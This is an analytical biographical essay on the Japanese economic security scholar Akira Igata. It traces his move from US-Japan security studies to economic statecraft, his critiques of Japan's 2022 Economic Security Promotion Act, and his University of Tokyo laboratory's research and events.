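# Akira Igata (井形彬): his career and his work on economic security

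## From US-Japan security studies to economic security, 2009 to 2019

Akira Igata (井形彬) is a Japanese scholar of international politics who works on economic security, the protection of a country's prosperity and safety from threats that come through trade, investment, supply chains and technology. Since June 2022 he has been a project lecturer at the University of Tokyo's Research Center for Advanced Science and Technology (RCAST), where he heads the Economic Security Intelligence Lab (ESIL). He also advises the Japanese government and companies, and comments on economic security in Japanese and foreign media.

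Economic security is a loose term, and Igata calls it something of a buzzword in Japan in his University of Tokyo staff profile, *Akira IGATA*. His Economic Security Intelligence Lab defines it in *About us* as safeguarding a nation's prosperity and stability, with critical infrastructure, supply chains and advanced technologies as the main concerns. Japan's 2022 National Security Strategy uses a similar definition, and the Stimson Center's *Defining Economic Security* objects that the aim is obvious but the threats and means remain unclear.

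A related term is economic statecraft, a government's use of economic tools, such as sanctions, export controls or aid, for foreign-policy and security ends. Kazuto Suzuki (2022) defines it in much the same way in *検証 エコノミック・ステイトクラフト*. China used economic statecraft when it cut off exports to Japan of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, during a political crisis. Japan strengthens its economic security when it lines up other suppliers so that the next embargo hurts less. The two can overlap, since a government that restricts exports of advanced chips both protects its own technology and puts pressure on would-be buyers. Such chips are also a standard example of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, because the same processor can run a company's data centre or a weapons programme.

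### Training and early work

Igata came to economic security from conventional security studies. He took a BA in international studies at International Christian University in Tokyo in March 2009 and an MA in political science at Columbia University in May 2010. RCAST lists nothing for the next five years, then a stay as visiting researcher at Cambridge's Faculty of Asian and Middle Eastern Studies from October 2015. It lists him as "ABD" ("all but dissertation") at Keio University's Department of Law in March 2018, meaning he had met all the requirements for a doctorate except the thesis. The Australian National University's National Security College calls him "Dr" in its profile, *Project Lecturer Akira Igata*, but his own university lists no later degree, so the title appears to be a mistake.

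His first listed publication is the chapter *The Gulf War and Japan's National Security Identity* (2015), written with Michael Green, an American specialist on Japan who had served on the White House's National Security Council staff. Green and Igata describe how Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 upset Japanese assumptions about power. Since Yoshida Shigeru was prime minister after the Second World War, Japan had relied on the United States for defence and concentrated on economic growth. Just before the crisis, they write, Japanese debate assumed that economic instruments would decide a country's influence and that geography made Japan indispensable to Washington. Japan paid some $13 billion towards the American-led campaign but sent no troops to the fighting, and it got more criticism than thanks. Green and Igata trace two lines of debate and action from that failure, one about collective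 security and the other about the US-Japan alliance. The Foreign Ministry also set up a Foreign Policy Bureau for long-term planning and crisis coordination.

The chapter is a little odd in light of Igata's later career. It describes a country that trusted economic tools too much, yet within three years he was writing that Japan neglected them. The two positions are compatible, because the failure of money without a strategy in 1990 is a reason to have a strategy rather than to give up on money. He and Brad Glosserman returned to the word "indispensable" in the title of a 2021 article on the alliance.

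The chapter appeared in a book co-edited by Barak Kushner, a historian at the Cambridge faculty that Igata visited. In November 2016 Igata published a Japanese translation of Kushner's *The Thought War* (2006), which covers the Japanese government's propaganda programmes from 1931 to 1945. Kushner rejects the usual postwar explanation that the nation went along because of emperor worship or military authoritarianism. He describes an organised effort at persuasion whose influence outlasted the empire. The translation is the earliest sign of Igata's interest in disinformation and influence operations, which are now among his listed research topics, though it is not evidence that he shares Kushner's views.

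### The submarine argument

A dispute over submarines shows most clearly how Igata reasoned before he turned to economic security. In early 2016 Australia was about to choose a foreign design for its next submarine fleet, and Japan was bidding. Hugh White, an Australian strategist, warned that besides billions of dollars, Tokyo would expect Australia to support Japan against China "politically, strategically and even militarily". Igata replied on 13 April in *Japan's submarine bid is a first date, not a marriage proposal* (2016), published by the Lowy Institute.

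Igata conceded that Tokyo regarded the sale as strategic. On its website, the Foreign Ministry justified the bid on the grounds of maritime security in the Asia-Pacific, trilateral cooperation and better submarines for Japan, and hardly mentioned business. He also accepted that the two countries saw China differently, citing the recent lease of the port of Darwin to a Chinese company, a deal he found hard to imagine in Japan.

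Igata disagreed with White about how far buying the submarines would bind Australia. Japan and Australia had been drawing closer in small steps since the early 1990s, including a joint declaration on security cooperation in 2007 and agreements on sharing military supplies in 2010, protecting military information in 2012 and transferring defence equipment in 2014. Igata saw the submarine purchase as another small step. For Australian crews to fight beside Japanese ones against China, as White imagined, the two governments would need a full alliance, and Igata knew of no official document or serious discussion in Tokyo that proposed one. He compared White to a father who forbids a date because the young man will expect marriage and three children. He also thought the two countries' differences over China were narrowing anyway, and pointed to the stronger language on Chinese land reclamation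 in Australia's 2016 Defence White Paper.

The Lowy Institute published a reply that challenged the dinner metaphor. It argued that two people can walk away from a dinner, whereas Australia would be committing itself to a programme lasting decades, on which its future military strength depended. If Japan later became disappointed with the relationship, the submarines would be in doubt too. The reply seems to have the stronger argument. Igata had good grounds for saying that nobody in Tokyo was drafting a treaty, but a buyer can depend on a seller without one. Dependence on a foreign supplier is a central problem of economic security, and he did not address it in 2016.

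The bid failed within weeks, when Australia chose a French design. According to The National Interest's *Why Doesn't Australia Want Japan's Submarines?*, Japan had shown little business sense and had relied on a personal friendship between two embattled leaders, which fits Igata's remark about the missing business case. A buyer can also withdraw after signing, as Australia did in 2021 when it dropped the French contract. Australia paid compensation, and France recalled its ambassador.

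### The Tama centre and Pacific Forum

In April 2017 Igata became a visiting professor at the Center for Rule-making Strategies of Tama University, a private university in Tokyo. The centre was less than a year old and had close ties to the consulting business. It held its founding press seminar on 29 June 2016 at the offices of Deloitte Tohmatsu Consulting, and the registration form, *多摩大学「ルール形成戦略研究所」創立記念プレスセミナー参加申込書* (2016), lists the firm as the secretariat. The founding director, Toshifumi Kokubun, was a Deloitte executive. His University of Tokyo staff profile, *Toshifumi KOKUBUN*, shows that he worked in consulting from 1998 onwards and became a professor at Tama and director of the centre in June 2016.

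"Rule-making strategy" is the idea that companies should help write the standards and regulations that shape their markets, instead of waiting to comply with them. In a notice about its video channel, *動画配信プラットフォーム「CRSTube」を開設*, the centre contends that Western business has long worked this way while the Japanese tend to treat rules as given, and that this is one reason Japan no longer produces very large innovations. From April 2017, the month Igata arrived, the centre offered companies a one-year training course, with a planned first intake of ten. The course was to include classes, fieldwork and contacts with policymakers in Japan and abroad, according to its prospectus, *ルール形成戦略の即戦力を育成する“CRSプログラム”のご紹介* (2017).

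The same prospectus lists Mineyuki Fukuda, then an MP for the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), in the centre's line-up. The LDP also had a parliamentary league, a voluntary group of its legislators, devoted to rule-making strategy. In May 2019 the league proposed that Japan create a "national economic council". Igata puts this proposal first in his chronology of Japan's economic security policy, drawn up for an April 2022 talk, *「経済安全保障推進法案」を巡る議論と日本経済* (2022), but he does not connect the league with his own centre. The shared vocabulary and Fukuda's place in the line-up make some contact between the two likely, but they do not show that the centre was involved in the proposal.

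By the time of that talk, Igata was both the centre's executive director and a visiting professor. Kokubun had moved to a project professorship at RCAST in October 2021, eight months before Igata joined. Kokubun is now chief economic security officer at the Japanese strategy firm of the consultancy EY, according to EY's *Prof. Toshifumi Kokubun*.

Tama also had ties to Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy think tank in Honolulu. Kokubun had been a senior fellow there since September 2014, and in 2018 Glosserman was both a visiting professor at Tama and a senior advisor at Pacific Forum. Igata also came to be affiliated with both. In April 2022 he gave his Pacific Forum title as Senior Adjunct Fellow, and after he moved to RCAST, Pacific Forum listed him as an Adjunct Senior Fellow. By 2026, Pacific Forum's *Akira Igata* listed him as a Senior Advisor.

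### The turn, 2018 to 2019

On 26 February 2018 Igata and Glosserman published an article on the website of the business magazine Toyo Keizai. Its title translates roughly as "The viewpoint missing from Japan's security policy: what is economic statecraft?" The article is the first on economic statecraft in Igata's selected list of publications.

The idea was already circulating among his colleagues. Earlier that month, Kokubun and Glosserman had argued for it at length in English in *Japan's New National Security Economy* (The National Interest, 2018). They credited Prime Minister Abe Shinzo with remaking Japanese security policy in five years through a National Security Council, the country's first National Security Strategy, a secrecy law, a reinterpretation of the constitution to allow collective self-defence, and looser rules on arms exports. But they found no plan for using economic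 power to influence other countries. By their count, the strategy mentioned "economy" or "economics" 65 times, yet they saw little use of economic tools for foreign policy apart from sanctions on North Korea. Their main example was aid. Japanese money for hospitals in Russia might win goodwill, but the government funded such projects one at a time and companies took them on for profit, with no framework showing how each was meant to improve relations with Moscow.

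Technology made the gap more urgent. American defence planners were looking outside the traditional arms industry for robotics, artificial intelligence, big data and unmanned systems, and national plans for civilian industry listed many of the same fields. Japan was strong in several of them. China favoured domestic firms under its "Made in China 2025" plans and had restricted tour groups to South Korea to punish the country for being willing to host American antimissile systems.

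Kokubun and Glosserman wanted a written geoeconomic strategy, close work with business, and a National Economic Security Council inside the National Security Secretariat (NSS), the cabinet body that coordinates security policy. The council is the most concrete of these proposals, and came 15 months before the LDP league's proposal. Their case is weaker on companies, because they assert that Japanese firms have "no appreciation" of how economic tools serve national interests but offer no evidence. They also report that a growing number of experts think other governments should adopt policies like China's instead of merely denouncing them. They never settle how much of that Japan should copy, though restricting tourism to punish a neighbour is quite different from protecting one's own chip designs.

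Igata wrote none of this, and it is uncertain how much of it he agreed with. But his co-author and his director had written it, and the Toyo Keizai title contains the same complaint that something is missing.

Igata's article in the March/April 2019 issue of the foreign-policy journal *Gaiko* has a title that means roughly "US-China competition intensifies over economic statecraft: how to deal with it". The emphasis had moved from Japan's lack of economic statecraft in 2018 to how Japan should cope with its use by the United States and China, which is closer to economic security as Igata has used the term since. The issue's special feature, which asked whether the two countries were heading for a new cold war, shows what had changed in between. In a discussion in the same issue, *米中「ビッグ・ディール」の可能性*, Toshiya Tsugami and Satoru Mori (2019) considered how the tariff talks might end. Mori traced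 the harder mood in Washington back to Barack Obama's second term and attributed it partly to American companies' complaints of unequal treatment in China.

Igata's publications show when he changed subject, but neither they nor his profiles explain why. On his University of Tokyo page, he attributes the field's growth to a stronger and more assertive China, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the second Trump administration, and the spread of dual-use technology. The invasion and Trump's return came years after the *Gaiko* article, so they cannot have influenced him in 2018. The timing suggests that the Tama centre prompted the change. He joined in April 2017, and ten months later he was writing on economic statecraft with another of its visiting professors. He may instead have gone to Tama because the subject already interested him, but his earlier work gives little evidence of that beyond the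 one sentence about who should be allowed to lease a port.

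## Arguments about Japan's economic statecraft and the 2022 law, 2020 to May 2022

Igata and Glosserman gave their fullest account of Japan's new policy in "Japan's New Economic Statecraft", which The Washington Quarterly published in 2021. An earlier draft is freely available as *Japan's burgeoning economic security strategy*, a policy paper that the European University Institute released in May 2022. The draft carries only Igata's name, but the argument is his and Glosserman's. It mostly describes early 2021, when Suga Yoshihide was prime minister.

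Igata and Glosserman start from the fact that Japan relies on the United States for defence, while China has been its largest trading partner since 2007. Security concerns pushed Tokyo towards a harder line on China and business interests towards a softer one, so it never settled on a consistent policy. The ministries and the LDP were divided, and the LDP's powerful secretary general, Nikai Toshihiro, favoured the softer line. Even so, Igata and Glosserman saw policy slowly giving more weight to security.

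### Who drove the change

Igata and Glosserman argue that politicians, more than officials, brought about this shift. Their main evidence is a December 2020 document by an LDP policy body, the Strategic Headquarters on the Creation of a New International Order, which recommended action in 16 areas, including supply chains, innovation and food security.

They also describe what the government had already done. The NSS set up a preparatory office in October 2019 and opened its economic division in April 2020. The division grew to about 20 people, making it the largest of the secretariat's seven units, and the foreign, trade and defence ministries created corresponding offices or posts. Japan's parliament, the Diet, also tightened the screening of foreign investment, so that foreign investors in sensitive industries needed clearance for a stake of 1% in a listed company, rather than 10%. The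 finance ministry's list of core industries covered 518 companies, or 14% of all listed companies, according to Gui (2022), in *Moving toward decoupling and collective resilience?*.

These were large changes, but they are not evidence of who wanted them. The LDP document of December 2020 cannot have led to either one, because the Diet passed the investment law in November 2019 and the NSS division opened five months later. The LDP league proposed a national economic council in May 2019, before both.

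Officials had started even earlier. In *Japan's Economic Statecraft*, Tatsushi Amano of the state-owned Japan Bank for International Cooperation points to a trade ministry subcommittee that reported in January 2017. It warned that civilian technology was becoming more important to armed forces, and that companies from emerging economies were acquiring technology by investing in developed economies. The subcommittee named no country, but Amano thinks it mainly had China in mind. He also counts twelve amendments to the foreign exchange law by February 2022, of which individual legislators introduced only one, in 2004. The cut from 10% to 1% was therefore a cabinet bill. Shigeru Kitamura, a former head of the NSS and so not a neutral source, writes in *経済安全保障政策の現段階* (2022) that he promoted economic security while in that post.

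Igata's accounts of why the ministries created new offices differ. In Foreign Affairs' *Japan Is Indispensable Again* (2021), he and Glosserman write that the growth of the NSS division prompted them. In the Japanese slides for his April 2022 talk, Igata instead credits an LDP recommendation. He also notes in the slides that the division in practice became a Covid unit because of the pandemic.

The thesis has better support elsewhere in the draft. The defence and foreign ministries at first resisted the expansion of the NSS for fear of losing influence, so somebody had to overrule them. Legislators also pushed for a law on human rights sanctions while the government, according to a newspaper headline that Igata and Glosserman cite, pushed to shelve it. How well the thesis fits the evidence depends largely on who counts as a politician. If Abe does, the NSS reorganisation fits. If the claim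 is about party legislators, it fits the human rights bill and the 16 areas well, but investment screening rather poorly.

### Measuring dependence on China

Igata and Glosserman report that Japan had a "strategic dependence" on China for over 700 imported goods, among the highest figures for an industrialised country. The number comes from a preliminary document of December 2020 by the Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China (IPAC), an international group of legislators concerned with policy towards China. IPAC took its test from the Henry Jackson Society, a British think tank. A country is strategically dependent on China for a product when all three of these conditions hold:

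- More than 50% of the country's imports of the product come from China.
- The country imports more of the product than it exports.
- China has more than 30% of world trade in the product.

For example, suppose Japan imports ¥10 billion of a certain pump each year, ¥6.5 billion (65%) of it from China, and exports ¥2 billion, making it a net importer. Suppose also that world trade in the pump is ¥200 billion, of which China supplies ¥80 billion (40%). The pump would be on the list. If China supplied only ¥40 billion (20%) of world trade, the pump would drop off the list even though Japan still bought 65% of its imports from China, on the reasoning that Japan could find other sellers.

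*Breaking the China Supply Chain*, by Rogers, Foxall and colleagues, had applied the test to 5,910 categories of goods in UN trade data. It found 595 dependent categories for Australia, 513 for New Zealand, 424 for the United States, 367 for Canada and 229 for the United Kingdom. If IPAC used the same categories, Japan's 700 would be about 12% of the total.

The count is a reasonable first screen but a poor measure of danger. It ignores domestic production, so a country that makes 95% of its pumps at home could still fail the test because of the few it imports. It also gives a garden ornament the same weight as an ingredient for antibiotics. Rogers and colleagues partly dealt with this by separately counting goods used in critical infrastructure, which made up 114 of the 424 American categories. Igata and Glosserman give no such breakdown for Japan. By April 2022 Igata was also IPAC's economic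 security adviser, which is not in his author's note in the draft.

### What Japan and the United States should do

The draft ends with proposals for Tokyo and Washington. Igata and Glosserman wanted regular ministerial talks on economic security, modelled on the existing committee of foreign and defence ministers, with working-level meetings that would include the intelligence agencies. They also proposed an annual conference on economic security like the Shangri-La Dialogue, Asia's main defence summit, and more money for the Blue Dot Network, an American, Japanese and Australian scheme that certifies good infrastructure projects. They argued that democracies should work out how far they rely on China and reduce that reliance, and that Japan and the United States should put economic recovery and innovation first because economic statecraft depends on a strong economy.

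They also wanted Japan to promote cybersecurity, smart cities, secure data and disaster planning in the Indo-Pacific, which had little to do with confronting China. They thought Japan was stronger in the region than people assumed. Japanese companies had invested $102.3 billion in Southeast Asia between 2013 and 2018, nearly twice the Chinese total.

In January 2022 Japan and the United States agreed to create an "economic 2+2", a dialogue between their foreign and economic ministers. It closely resembles the committee that Igata and Glosserman had publicly proposed six months earlier, but this is no evidence that they influenced the decision, because a ministerial meeting was an obvious next step. The two governments had announced an economic security dialogue soon after the NSS division opened, and Biden and Suga had agreed on a wider partnership on technology and supply chains in April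 2021.

In the Foreign Affairs article, Igata and Glosserman use the same material to argue to American readers that economic security had made Japan an indispensable ally again, because of its technology, its regional connections and the trust it enjoys in Southeast Asia. They acknowledge that Tokyo had designed many of its measures to match Washington's. They also list upcoming measures, including secret patents, a think tank on emerging technology, and security clearances for people in private companies. The article promotes Japan more than the draft does and leaves out the LDP's divisions over China.

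### Deterrence and its costs

The boldest proposal in the draft is deterrence. Igata and Glosserman wanted Japan, the United States and their partners to identify what China needs from other countries and warn that they might withhold it if Beijing used economic coercion. Their example is the most advanced equipment for making semiconductors. Japanese, American and Dutch companies hold most of that market, and China cannot easily buy such machines elsewhere, so a threat to stop selling them should carry weight.

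Yongtao Gui, a scholar of international relations at Peking University, argues that coercive economic statecraft also hurts the countries that use it. Exporters lose customers to foreign rivals, and importers must pay to rebuild their supply chains. The target retaliates and speeds up its own innovation. Over time, restrictions on people, technology and capital also slow innovation at home. American rules harm companies in allied countries too, and Gui gives examples from Japan. After Washington restricted sales to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, the memory maker Kioxia had to stop supplying it and postponed what would have been Japan's largest share offering of 2020. Sony suspended sales of image sensors to Huawei, its second-largest customer for them after Apple.

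Gui also argues that a country uses up its leverage when it cuts trade, because the leverage comes from that trade. A Chinese state fund paid for his research, and his conclusion that Washington and Tokyo should show restraint suits Beijing. But the costs to Kioxia and Sony do not depend on his politics, and he cites the Japanese scholar Yuzo Murayama, who wanted multilateral export rules partly to avoid cutting off sales to China completely.

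Igata and Glosserman have a partial answer. They propose a warning, which costs little if it works because the trade continues. They also call a broad multilateral approach essential. This deals with much of Gui's point about foreign rivals, because if all three equipment-making countries act together, a Japanese company that gives up a sale is less likely to lose it to an American or Dutch one.

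The draft does not discuss China's response or how long the leverage would last, although a credible threat to withhold chipmaking machines gives China a reason to build its own. The recommendations are also hard to reconcile. Igata and Glosserman list exports, tourism and foreign students both among the areas where democracies should depend less on China and among those where China's needs could deter it. Japan can hardly reduce its sales to China and keep all the influence those sales bring. A selective policy might work, if Japan kept selling chipmaking machines to China while relying less on Chinese tourists, but Igata and Glosserman do not say which ties they would keep.

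Later events give the argument mixed support. According to the American *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025), China had spent at least five years reducing its own reliance on imports while deepening the world's reliance on its exports. Gui predicted this response, though Japanese threats may not have caused it. In November 2025 Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's existence and justify a military response. China stopped importing Japanese seafood, banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan and advised its citizens not to travel there, according to *Japan Can't Go It Alone* (Blumenthal, Kuiken and Schriver, 2026). Japan had already restricted its exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023 and 2025, so China's need for such machines was known, but it did not prevent the coercion. The episode does not fully test the proposal, which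 required allies to act together, because Blumenthal and colleagues were still urging Washington to do its part.

### The Economic Security Promotion Act

By early 2022 the policy had reached the Diet as a bill. On 1 April, Igata briefed foreign journalists on it at the Foreign Press Center Japan (FPCJ), in a session for 35 people described in FPCJ's *The Japanese Economy and the Debate Surrounding the Economic Security Promotion Act* (2022). In his English slides, *Issues surrounding the “Economic Security Promotion Act (ESPA)” and Japanese economy* (2022), he argued that the Abe and Suga governments had already decided most of the contents. Every major party had endorsed economic security in some form, and he thought the Diet was unlikely to reject the bill, which passed on 11 May.

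His questions about the bill were more interesting than his forecast. He based them largely on newspaper reports from January and February, and the Japanese slides describe the cabinet's approval on 25 February as upcoming, so some of the questions concern details he could not yet check against a final text.

The government would support companies that secured supply chains for critical goods. Igata asked how it would define "critical", since energy, food, water, chips and medicines could all qualify. He also asked how officials would judge a supply chain vulnerable, whether by the country involved, the degree of reliance, or the risk of human rights abuses. He warned that the subsidies might be unfair without objective guidelines.

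The law defines such goods only in general terms, with no numerical threshold like the 50% and 30% in the dependence test. In Japanese Law Translation's version of the *Act on the Promotion of Ensuring National Security* (2022), Article 7 has the cabinet designate goods that are vital to people's lives or widely needed, and for which Japan relies too heavily on outside sources or is likely to. What counts as "too heavily" is a matter of judgement. Article 6 requires the prime minister to consult experts on the guidelines. Companies may submit a supply plan to apply for support, whereas Igata's English slides had described the plans as compulsory. The cabinet named the first goods only on 23 December 2022, in the *Enforcement Order of the Act on the Promotion of Ensuring National Security* (2022).

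Patent offices normally publish applications, which is a problem if the invention could help a foreign military. The bill proposed keeping some applications secret after a two-stage review. In his Japanese slides, Igata asked whether existing patent law would be enough, how many applications a year the government expected to withhold, and how it would calculate payment to the inventors.

By passing the law, the Diet decided that new powers were necessary. Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Economic Security Promotion Act* describes the procedure for keeping patent applications secret. The Patent Office picks out applications in sensitive fields, such as nuclear technology and advanced weapons, and the Cabinet Office weighs the danger of publication against the harm that secrecy would do to industry. A secrecy order lasts up to a year and can be renewed. The inventor may not disclose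 the invention or file for a patent abroad, and the state compensates for losses that would ordinarily result. The outline does not give a formula for compensation or an expected number of cases.

Igata expected a fund of about ¥500 billion for critical technologies and a new think tank to advise the ministries. He doubted that Japan needed a new one when universities and existing think tanks might do the work. He also wanted to know who would choose the researchers on the public-private councils, and feared that the process would become a scramble for subsidies.

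The law allows his alternative, because the prime minister may entrust the studies to any capable research institution. The minister who funds a project sets up its council with the lead researcher's consent, and its members must keep secrets shared with them, as civil servants do. Researchers may in principle publish their results. These rules determine who sits on a council once a project exists, but they do not remove the risk of a scramble over which projects get funded.

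The infrastructure pillar would require large companies in 14 sectors, from electricity and railways to credit cards, to undergo government screening before installing critical equipment. Igata noticed that it added broadcasting and postal services to the sectors on Japan's existing cybersecurity list but left out medical services, chemicals and government services. His main concern was how to distinguish security from protectionism. Unless officials excluded every foreign product, they would need a way to decide which ones to exclude, and other governments might complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO). He also suggested subsidies to help companies replace risky systems they had already installed.

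Under the law, officials assess whether someone outside Japan is likely to misuse the equipment to disrupt a service. They normally have 30 days to decide, or up to four months in difficult cases. They can then recommend changes and, if the company refuses without good reason, order them. Article 5 limits such controls to what is reasonably necessary for security. The lower house added a resolution calling for fair competition and respect for treaties, according to a translation published by the American Chamber of Commerce in Japan (ACCJ). These safeguards give a foreign supplier a basis for arguing its case, but a ministry that wanted to favour domestic firms could still describe its preference as a judgement about risk.

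On 25 May, after the vote, Igata's slides for a talk on the aerospace and defence industries still listed the definition of strategic goods, the reach of patent secrecy, the choice of technologies, and the balance between security, industrial policy and protectionism as open issues. They no longer included his question about existing patent law. He had also become more definite about supply chains, saying it was unrealistic either to bring all production home or to rely only on allies and partners. The Diet has since revised the act, most recently on 10 June 2026, according to the Communist Party newspaper Shimbun Akahata.

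### IPAC and human rights

Igata's work with IPAC brought him closer to legislators than to the ministries that would run the new law. IPAC's *Prof. Akira Igata* lists him as an adviser, with human rights diplomacy among his fields. In 2022 he gave his title as economic security adviser. Legislators from most of the main Japanese parties had formed a counterpart, the Japan Parliamentary Alliance on China, in July 2020. Komeito, then the LDP's coalition partner, and the Communist Party did not join.

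One of the Japanese group's main aims was a version of the Magnitsky Act, the American law that allows sanctions on foreigners responsible for serious human rights abuses. It also wanted Japanese companies to check their global supply chains for abuses, and the next National Security Strategy to base economic security on human rights principles. Igata and Glosserman present these aims as part of the same political awakening as the LDP's 16 areas. In his April 2022 slides, Igata counted abuses in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong among the reasons for Japan's interest in economic security.

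Sanctions over human rights are clearly economic statecraft, but supply-chain checks are harder to classify. Cotton picked by forced labourers may still arrive on time, so the abuse does not by itself make the supply less secure. It becomes a risk to the buyer when governments ban such goods or customers refuse them. Igata does not explain this link in the draft or the slides, though he needed to if human rights were to count in judging which supply chains are vulnerable. The 2022 act has no pillar on human rights, and Article 7 does not list them among the grounds for designating a critical product.

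## At the University of Tokyo since 2022: laboratory, policy advice and public commentary

Igata joined RCAST in June 2022, a few weeks after the Diet passed the Economic Security Promotion Act. He became a project lecturer (*tokunin kōshi*), a fixed-term post for a particular project that ranks below associate professor. He still holds that rank and runs a laboratory under his own name, though he does not have a permanent chair.

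By 2023 he was directing RCAST's Economic Security Research Program (ESRP), which appears to be an earlier name for today's Economic Security Intelligence Lab (ESIL). Both websites carry the same news item about a webinar in May 2023, but ESRP's version gives his title as its director and ESIL's gives his university rank. ESRP's *Ok! Cozy up!* (2024) still used the old name in December 2024, and by December 2025 the laboratory was announcing seminars under the new one. The word "intelligence" fits what RCAST describes as Japan's effort to build an "economic intelligence" framework, a system for following and analysing other countries' institutions and policies.

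### Inside the laboratory

RCAST's *Economic Security Intelligence* lists two members, Igata and Maya Sobchuk, who works on disinformation. Visiting and affiliated researchers from about a dozen countries and territories, including Ukraine, India and South Korea, work alongside them.

Public symposia are the most visible part of the work. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, spoke at one in June 2025. In the first half of 2026 the laboratory hosted Germany's transport minister, Finland's minister of economic affairs, Iceland's foreign minister and an assistant secretary general of NATO. The announcement of the Icelandic event, held in February, in the Economic Security Intelligence Lab's *Events* connects Iceland with Japan's economic security through undersea cables, Arctic shipping routes, mineral reserves and geothermal energy. This range of topics helps the laboratory attract ministers,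 but it also makes it harder to answer the old complaint that "economic security" is vague.

Other events are closer to research, such as a seminar on supply chains that the laboratory held in December 2025 with FRONTEO, a Japanese data-analysis company, and the Institute of Developing Economies, a government-backed research body. One of the methods discussed uses input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry at home and abroad. An analyst can use such a table to trace the effects of a metal shortage through parts makers to the car industry. But the table shows only industry averages, so it can miss a single factory that several carmakers unknowingly depend on. Data on transactions between individual companies can reveal that factory, and researchers have begun to use large language models to develop new techniques of this kind. These methods could improve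 on the IPAC count of Japan's dependence on China.

The laboratory also arranges private meetings with foreign officials. In a column for RCAST, Igata recalls visiting four embassies in one day for closed-door talks, and sometimes landing at Haneda airport and going straight to the departure lobby. He writes that he follows policy abroad to work out what it means for Japanese government and industry, and turns his findings into papers and recommendations.

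Students can attend some of the closed meetings as well as the symposia. The laboratory's Young Leaders Program also uses policy simulations, in which participants take roles and respond to an imagined problem. In August 2025, after a NATO conference at the Osaka Expo, 70 students from 25 universities took part in one. The laboratory scheduled four introductory sessions for high-school students in March 2026, two of them online.

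### How governments get companies to cooperate

Private companies own most supply chains, so a government that wants to change them must pay, persuade or compel those companies. Igata and Victor Ferguson, a foreign research fellow at RCAST, studied this problem in a project that ran from September 2023 to March 2026. According to KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research, they aimed to explain when, why and how governments in the Indo-Pacific succeed in getting companies to reorganise their business for national security. The grant was ¥1.3 million (roughly $9,000), enough for fieldwork and conferences but not for a research team.

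According to its first-year progress report, the project built a database of economic security policies and cooperation agreements as a basis for comparing countries. It also drafted two papers, one mostly conceptual and the other mostly empirical, and planned two more. A special issue of a journal was to examine the role of companies, with a workshop at the University of Tokyo in June 2024. The report mentions related work as published or forthcoming but does not give the title of any paper from the project.

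The question is difficult to answer. If a government subsidises companies that move production out of China and 50 of them move, some might have left anyway because of rising wages or American tariffs. To measure the subsidy's effect, the researchers would need to know what those companies would have done without it, and comparing countries helps only if they are otherwise fairly alike. Igata had asked in 2022 how Japan would award its own subsidies, so the project continues an earlier interest. He is the principal investigator but may not have written the drafts, because the grant supports visiting fellows and formally puts their host in charge.

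Igata also took part in a project on trade secrets that covered fiscal years 2021 to 2023, led by the legal scholar Katsuya Tamai at Shinshu University. The project combined intellectual property law with criminal law, and its keywords include secret patents and the American law on economic espionage. Patent secrecy was also one of the parts of the bill for the 2022 act that Igata had questioned. The only publication listed in KAKEN's *井形 彬 Igata Akira* is a 23-page article from this project on the progress and prospects of economic security policy, published in 2023 in the journal *Bōeki to Kanzei* ("Trade and Tariffs").

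### Universities, Europe and chips

On 11 May 2023, Igata spoke at a webinar of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. The Economic Security Intelligence Lab's *The Implications of Japan's New Economic Security Law* (2023) reports that he described joint research between many Japanese universities and Chinese companies as a current problem, given China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which Beijing tries to make civilian technology available to its armed forces. A Japanese chemist who helps a Chinese company improve a battery could therefore end up helping the Chinese navy.

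He had found a real gap, because none of the four parts of the 2022 act screens universities' research partners. But the summary includes no figure for "many" and no list of the fields that worried him most. Those details matter for policy. Export controls can already require a licence for transferring listed technology, so the hard cases are collaborations in unlisted fields. Banning all of them would stop a good deal of harmless research.

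Universities also face outside pressure over what they study. In December 2025 Igata moderated a webinar on academic freedom with Laura Murphy, a scholar of forced labour in China's Uyghur region. According to the announcement, interference with Murphy's research led Sheffield Hallam University in Britain to discontinue it in 2025. Concern about Chinese partners is consistent with concern about Chinese pressure, since each gives an outside power some influence over a university. Still, government limits on whom universities may work with also reduce their autonomy, and anyone who wants tighter rules has to decide how much of that to accept.

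In June 2023, while the European Commission was preparing an economic security strategy, the news site Euractiv asked Igata about Japan's experience. He said the European Union could learn from Japan's measures on supply chains and critical infrastructure, according to the Economic Security Intelligence Lab's *Euractive* (2023). In a post about the article, he wrote that he had also discussed how companies were responding. The EU could learn from the design of Japan's scheme but hardly from its results, because the cabinet had named the first critical goods only six months before.

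In 2021 Igata and Glosserman proposed using chipmaking equipment as leverage over China. On 31 March 2023 the Japanese government announced export controls on 23 more types of this equipment, according to *Japan's proposed semiconductor export controls will cause unnecessary damage* (2023), a hostile commentary in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. The trade ministry issued the rules on 23 May, and they took effect on 23 July. Exporters need a licence for a machine that uses certain technologies or exceeds set performance thresholds. The rules apply to all destinations, as CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* points out, although much of the press assumed that China was the target. In January 2025 the ministry proposed controls on further chip-related items.

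Igata spoke about the industry in a Daiwa Anglo-Japanese Foundation webinar on 1 June 2023, nine days after the ministry issued the rules. According to the summary in ESRP's *Global Chip War* (2023), he discussed the future of Japanese semiconductors and the plans of private companies. The summary includes no opinion on the licences. His 2021 proposal does not reliably show what he thought of them, because someone could support a threat and still have doubts about a licence rule, which gives officials a say over every sale from the first day.

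### The United States, NATO and China

On 4 December 2024, a month after Donald Trump's re-election, Igata discussed a symposium his programme had just held with NATO on a Nippon Broadcasting radio programme. ESRP reports that he called cooperation between NATO and the Indo-Pacific important at a time when elections had made politics in the liberal democracies unstable. He argued that the two regions had become connected in practice, because China was backing Russia's war in Ukraine and North Korea had sent troops to Europe. This is good evidence that the adversaries cooperate across regions, but weaker evidence of what NATO would do for Japan, since the alliance's mutual defence clause does not extend to Asia. Joint work on technology or disinformation would be easier to arrange, and NATO's assistant secretary general spoke at the laboratory in 2026 about emerging technologies.

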